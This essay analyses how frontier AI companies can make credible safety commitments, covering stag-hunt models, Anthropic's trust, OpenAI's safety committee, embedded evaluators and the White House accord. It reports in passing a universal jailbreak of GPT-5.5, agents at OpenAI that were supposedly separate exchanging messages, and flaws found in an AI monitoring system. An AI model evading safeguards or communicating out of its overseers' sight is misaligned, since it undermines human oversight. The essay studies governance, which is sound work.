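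Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. He acknowledged the details still needed work and linked the plan to his own proposal for an industry standards body to test frontier models before release. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported outside auditors and efforts to make the proposal "more than just talk".

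Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His answer suggests Meta might hold back a model when it saw a problem, but would not necessarily slow down because its rivals did.

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed Amodei's plan. Even a full endorsement would have been weak evidence that they would hold back, because a company planning to race would also benefit if its rivals slowed down. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that a rival would hold back. If every rival that would hold back endorses the plan, and so do nine in ten of those that would race, an endorsement raises the estimate to 62.5%, still below the two-thirds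 needed for the developer to hold back in the stag hunt. If only half of those that would race endorse the plan, the estimate rises to 75%, and the developer holds back.

Another difficulty, which Karpf raised, is that the company asking everyone to slow down was winning the race. If a slowdown preserves everyone's position, the leader gains more from it than the companies behind. Suppose the leader gets 5 points when everyone holds back and a follower gets 3, while the other payoffs in the stag hunt stay the same. The leader then needs to be only 50% confident that its rival will hold back, but the follower needs to be certain. A follower can therefore refuse even if it is just as worried about safety, and the leader may be willing to slow down more because it is ahead than because of its principles.

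Governments gave the companies little reason to expect wider restraint. Alberto recounts that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times portrayed the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. The two governments did start to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents that month, but reporting incidents does not require either country to slow its AI development.

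### What the companies did by December

On 30 November, Anthropic went further on its own than it had in September, with its 14-day wait and six-week delay. The Straits Times noted that Amodei wanted the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone. The gap is what one would expect from a company that would hold back much longer if its rivals had to as well. It could also mean that Anthropic wanted credit for a promise that disrupted little of its work. In Häggström's scenario, where AI needs six more generations to reach a decisive level of capability, waiting 14 days each time would add only 12 weeks in total.

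The six-week delay to training was larger, but rivals had no published schedule to check it against. Tech Trenches pointed out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October, which makes it more likely that the delay was real. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing, which would make up for some of the lost time.

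No rival seems to have announced a matching delay by early December. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts other outlets' articles. Hassabis had not promised to postpone any of them. Anthropic kept releasing models too, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay. These releases don't settle whether either company had slowed its research, because companies finish much of the work on a model long before they release it.

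Amodei also described a way to encourage restraint without an agreement, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. Attracting recruits raises the payoff for holding back alone above the 0 shown in the table. If it adds 1 point, a developer in the stag hunt needs to be only 50% sure that its rival will hold back, and if it adds more than 2, the developer should hold back whatever its rival does.

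This probably works better for publishing a safety report than for giving up a large lead, since a few good recruits are unlikely to make up for months of lost progress. The strategy also contains a conflict, because Amodei thinks it works best for the leading company, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to stay in front. He also worries that job candidates may praise a safety practice mainly to show that they fit in.

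OpenAI's answer on the same day focused on what rivals can see. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would also have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI had decided to help set the thresholds by publishing its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although it considered the figures commercially sensitive. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of AI progress, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

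If every developer published such figures honestly, a company would notice sooner that a rival was racing, so a conditional promise would be safer to make. But the figures could also make the race worse. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams tend to take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that is only slightly behind can see how little safety it must give up to win. Developers that want to slow down together would therefore benefit most from evidence that their rivals are holding back, such as a pause in a training run. A capability score for a rival's latest model can't provide that evidence by itself.

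## Handing the check or the decision to an outsider

A developer that wants its rivals to believe it has paused a training run could let someone those rivals trust watch its computers. It could go further and let that person decide when the run resumes. People often use others in this way to make their word believable. For example, a shopkeeper who finds it hard to refuse credit can tell customers that only her stricter partner may grant it.

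In the three-step game, handing the decision to an outsider who cares only about safety has the same effect as a penalty heavy enough to make the careless developer hold back. The careless developer's average result would fall from 1 point to −2.5, so it would hand over the decision only in return for more than 3.5 points of goodwill. If the goodwill is less than that, only careful developers do so.

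The outsider must have different incentives from the developer. A director who owns a lot of the company's shares has nearly the same reason to release the model as the chief executive does.

### Looking, publishing and stopping

An outsider who can inspect a company but can't publish what they find can see a breach, but the public can't. If the outsider can also publish, employees, customers and officials can learn of the breach and punish the company for it. But they may not want to, and even if every breach becomes public, the punishment may be too small to deter the company.

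The UK's AI Security Institute could test the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and report what it found. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safeguards on many different requests, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), thinks outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools, such as a duty on companies to fix the faults testers find.

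An outsider with the power to stop the company makes punishment unnecessary, because the company can't break its promise. The outsider can also decide what a vague promise means. But this works only if the company can't dismiss the outsider or take the power back when it wants to release a model.

### Anthropic's trust

The five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees for one-year terms, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic's announcement of a later appointment. The trust holds one share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It can't directly dismiss the CEO, Dario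 Amodei, and would have to act through the board, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

The trust's majority on the board is less secure than it looks. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust alone elects three directors. The other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold a majority of those shareholders' votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but that director can't join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the trust and the founders disagreed about a dangerous release, the decision could depend on a director both had accepted.

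Under the trust's original terms, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change its powers without the trustees' consent. The founders now hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. If those terms still apply and the founders' votes count in full, the founders could block any such change but would need other shareholders' votes to make one.

These arrangements protect Anthropic's mission better against outside investors than against its own leaders, whose promises are the ones in doubt. Replacing directors is a slow way to stop a release. Anthropic only has to consult the trust about its safety policy, so it did not need the trust's consent to drop its pause commitment in February 2026. In a serious dispute, the trustees would probably need the support of many employees. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but staff opposition forced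 it to back down within a week.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit has a more direct power, because its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release. This is one of the terms on which the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in October 2025, according to a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring. Those terms also require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security.

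The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had formally requested a delay twice and had met no pushback. The public doesn't know when or why it made the requests, so outsiders can't easily judge whether either delay hurt the company much.

But the committee is not very independent. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sits on the company's board. OpenAI agreed that within a year of the restructuring it would appoint a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, but it had not done so by the September report. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit also owns a stake in OpenAI worth close to $200 billion, so a long pause could reduce its wealth. Anthropic's trustees don't have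 that conflict, but they can't halt a release.

The power to stop is also useless if nobody tells its holder that something is wrong. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI noticed that supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages. The campaign group could not find out whether the committee had heard about this or earlier failures.

OpenAI can't rewrite its agreement with California's attorney general on its own, so the agreement is harder to get out of than a safety framework. But officials still have to be willing to enforce it.

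### Outside reviewers and embedded evaluators

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For METR's 2025 pilot review, Anthropic shared unpublished internal material, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees (METR 2025). In May 2026, METR reviewed a section on AI that automates research and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, questions and framing.

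No delay seems to have followed. METR reviewed two sections of the next report in October and November. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR doubted the report's methods that autumn but agreed that the risk was low.

Someone who reviews a finished report depends heavily on what the company chose to put in it. The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised on 12 September 2026 would see more of the work itself. By 15 October, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise those redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

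OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approved of the evaluators chosen but found that the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, and evaluators can't use Slack, where staff talk to each other. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the check that matters most for the credibility of its promises.

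| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review a report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Faculty, owned by Accenture | Anthropic | Test models and whether they behave as intended | Anthropic pays, and has other business with Accenture |
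| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, not the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
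| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

By December, Anthropic had kept most of its pledge in its work with METR, but not with its other evaluators, and OpenAI had begun a much narrower programme. Both companies choose their evaluators, and either could let a voluntary arrangement lapse.

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, but the dismissals may still make their former colleagues more cautious about talking to evaluators.

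### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. They wrote that "we believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and the Cato Institute describe the layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
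2. An internal team has enough power to make the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls and the team.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the team and reviews the reports.

A former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investment wrote in Homeland Security Newswire that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement, because nobody could prove the sentence false. All six companies could believe that each company should hire an auditor even if none of them ever did. They used "will" only to promise regular meetings about standards and best practices.

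The official's committee requires agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. To be effective, the accord would have to change what a company does after a bad audit, but nothing in the four layers obliges the company to delay a model. Outsiders could verify that a company has an auditor and a board committee, but not that its controls are "robust", a word the signatories left undefined, as Luiza Jarovsky, an expert on AI governance, noted in Nautilus. The auditor would monitor the company, but the company picks the auditor, and the reports go to its own board. As for enforcement, the companies agreed to no penalties. The Federal Trade Commission might sue over a broken public promise, but Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

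The Cato Institute is more favourable. It calls the companies' commitments explicit and clear, and likes that they can choose an auditor without a government licensing scheme. Auditors may find faults before anyone gets hurt. After an accident, their work could help a court distinguish negligence from bad luck. Courts might come to treat the four layers as standard practice, which would put pressure on developers that hadn't signed, though Cato expects this to take time.

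Cato's summary, however, describes steps that companies "must" take, while the companies wrote "should". Cato's case depends on officials and courts treating a recommendation as a duty. OpenAI gave that hope some support by presenting its agreements with the four evaluators as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. The signatories also wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

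### Deposits and outside consent

Patell and Guest suggest a kind of escrow for states that a developer could also use. It would deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if it broke a promise, so nobody would have to win a lawsuit to collect a fine. If an early release would gain the developer $500 million and a breach had an 80% chance of leading to forfeiture, the deposit would have to exceed $625 million to deter a breach. Anthropic could afford that, since it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal. A developer that kept its word would lose little, because the deposit could earn interest.

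The deposit would fail if the gain from a breach grew far beyond it. A deposit of shares would rise in value with the company. At the price in its share offering, 1% of Anthropic's outstanding shares was worth about $11 billion. But even if the company were certain to forfeit that 1%, this wouldn't deter a breach that raised its value by more than about 1%. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which shows that a company can part with shares on this scale. Those shares don't work as a deposit, though, because Anthropic gives them up whether or not it keeps its safety promises.

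Someone also has to decide whether a breach has occurred. A judge appointed by the company may be lenient, and a campaign group that would receive the forfeited deposit has a reason to find a breach. It would be better to send the money to an unrelated charity and let a panel decide, provided that neither the company nor its critics alone chose the members. The promise would also have to be precise, because a company would rarely lose a deposit that backed a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

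A company could require an outsider's consent to any weakening of a promise, as Anthropic could do with its trust. This would fail if the company could replace an outsider who refused. The company could also reinterpret the promise without changing its text, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex. The outsider would therefore also need the final say on what the promise means.

### Secrecy, capture and lost flexibility

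AI companies worry that evaluators will carry their secrets to rivals. The worry is reasonable, because METR works with several developers and disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information. Companies can reduce the risk without keeping evaluators out. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to a pilot at OpenAI last summer, and that both had an escort and used OpenAI's devices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

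A reviewer who has seen a redacted passage can tell readers whether it mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The summer pilot at OpenAI lacked this protection because the researchers couldn't independently disclose redactions.

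Evaluators may also go easy on a company they depend on. In an open letter covered by Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that standard. METR says it refuses money from AI developers, though they give it free use of their models for testing. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed a claim, which it had not verified, that an early investor's Anthropic shares help to fund METR's donors. Even if that is true, Anthropic can't cancel a donor's grant as it could cancel a contract.

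The possibility of capture should make readers doubt praise more than criticism. Suppose an honest auditor would clear 90% of safe companies and 20% of unsafe ones, while a captured auditor would clear them all. If a company is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a clean report from the honest auditor raises the chance that it is safe to 82%. If the auditor is equally likely to be honest or captured, a clean report raises that chance only to 61%. A critical report lowers it to 11% either way, because only the honest auditor would write one. This is a reason to take METR's critical review of May 2026 seriously, even for readers who have doubts about METR's funding.

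Even honest evaluators may be too few to find a breach. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell noted that banks get whole teams. If six people can read a tenth of the relevant records, and evidence of a breach is equally likely to be anywhere in them, they have a 10% chance of finding it. Tips from employees would improve those odds considerably.

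The objection about flexibility applies mostly to outsiders who can stop a release. They may be too cautious, because people will blame them for a disaster they allowed but rarely for a useful model they delayed. A company could limit the harm from overcautious vetoes by letting each one lapse after 30 days unless a separate panel renewed it. In a very close race, a developer may be unwilling to risk even a 30-day delay. But OpenAI's committee has formally requested at least two delays, and the company has remained at the frontier.
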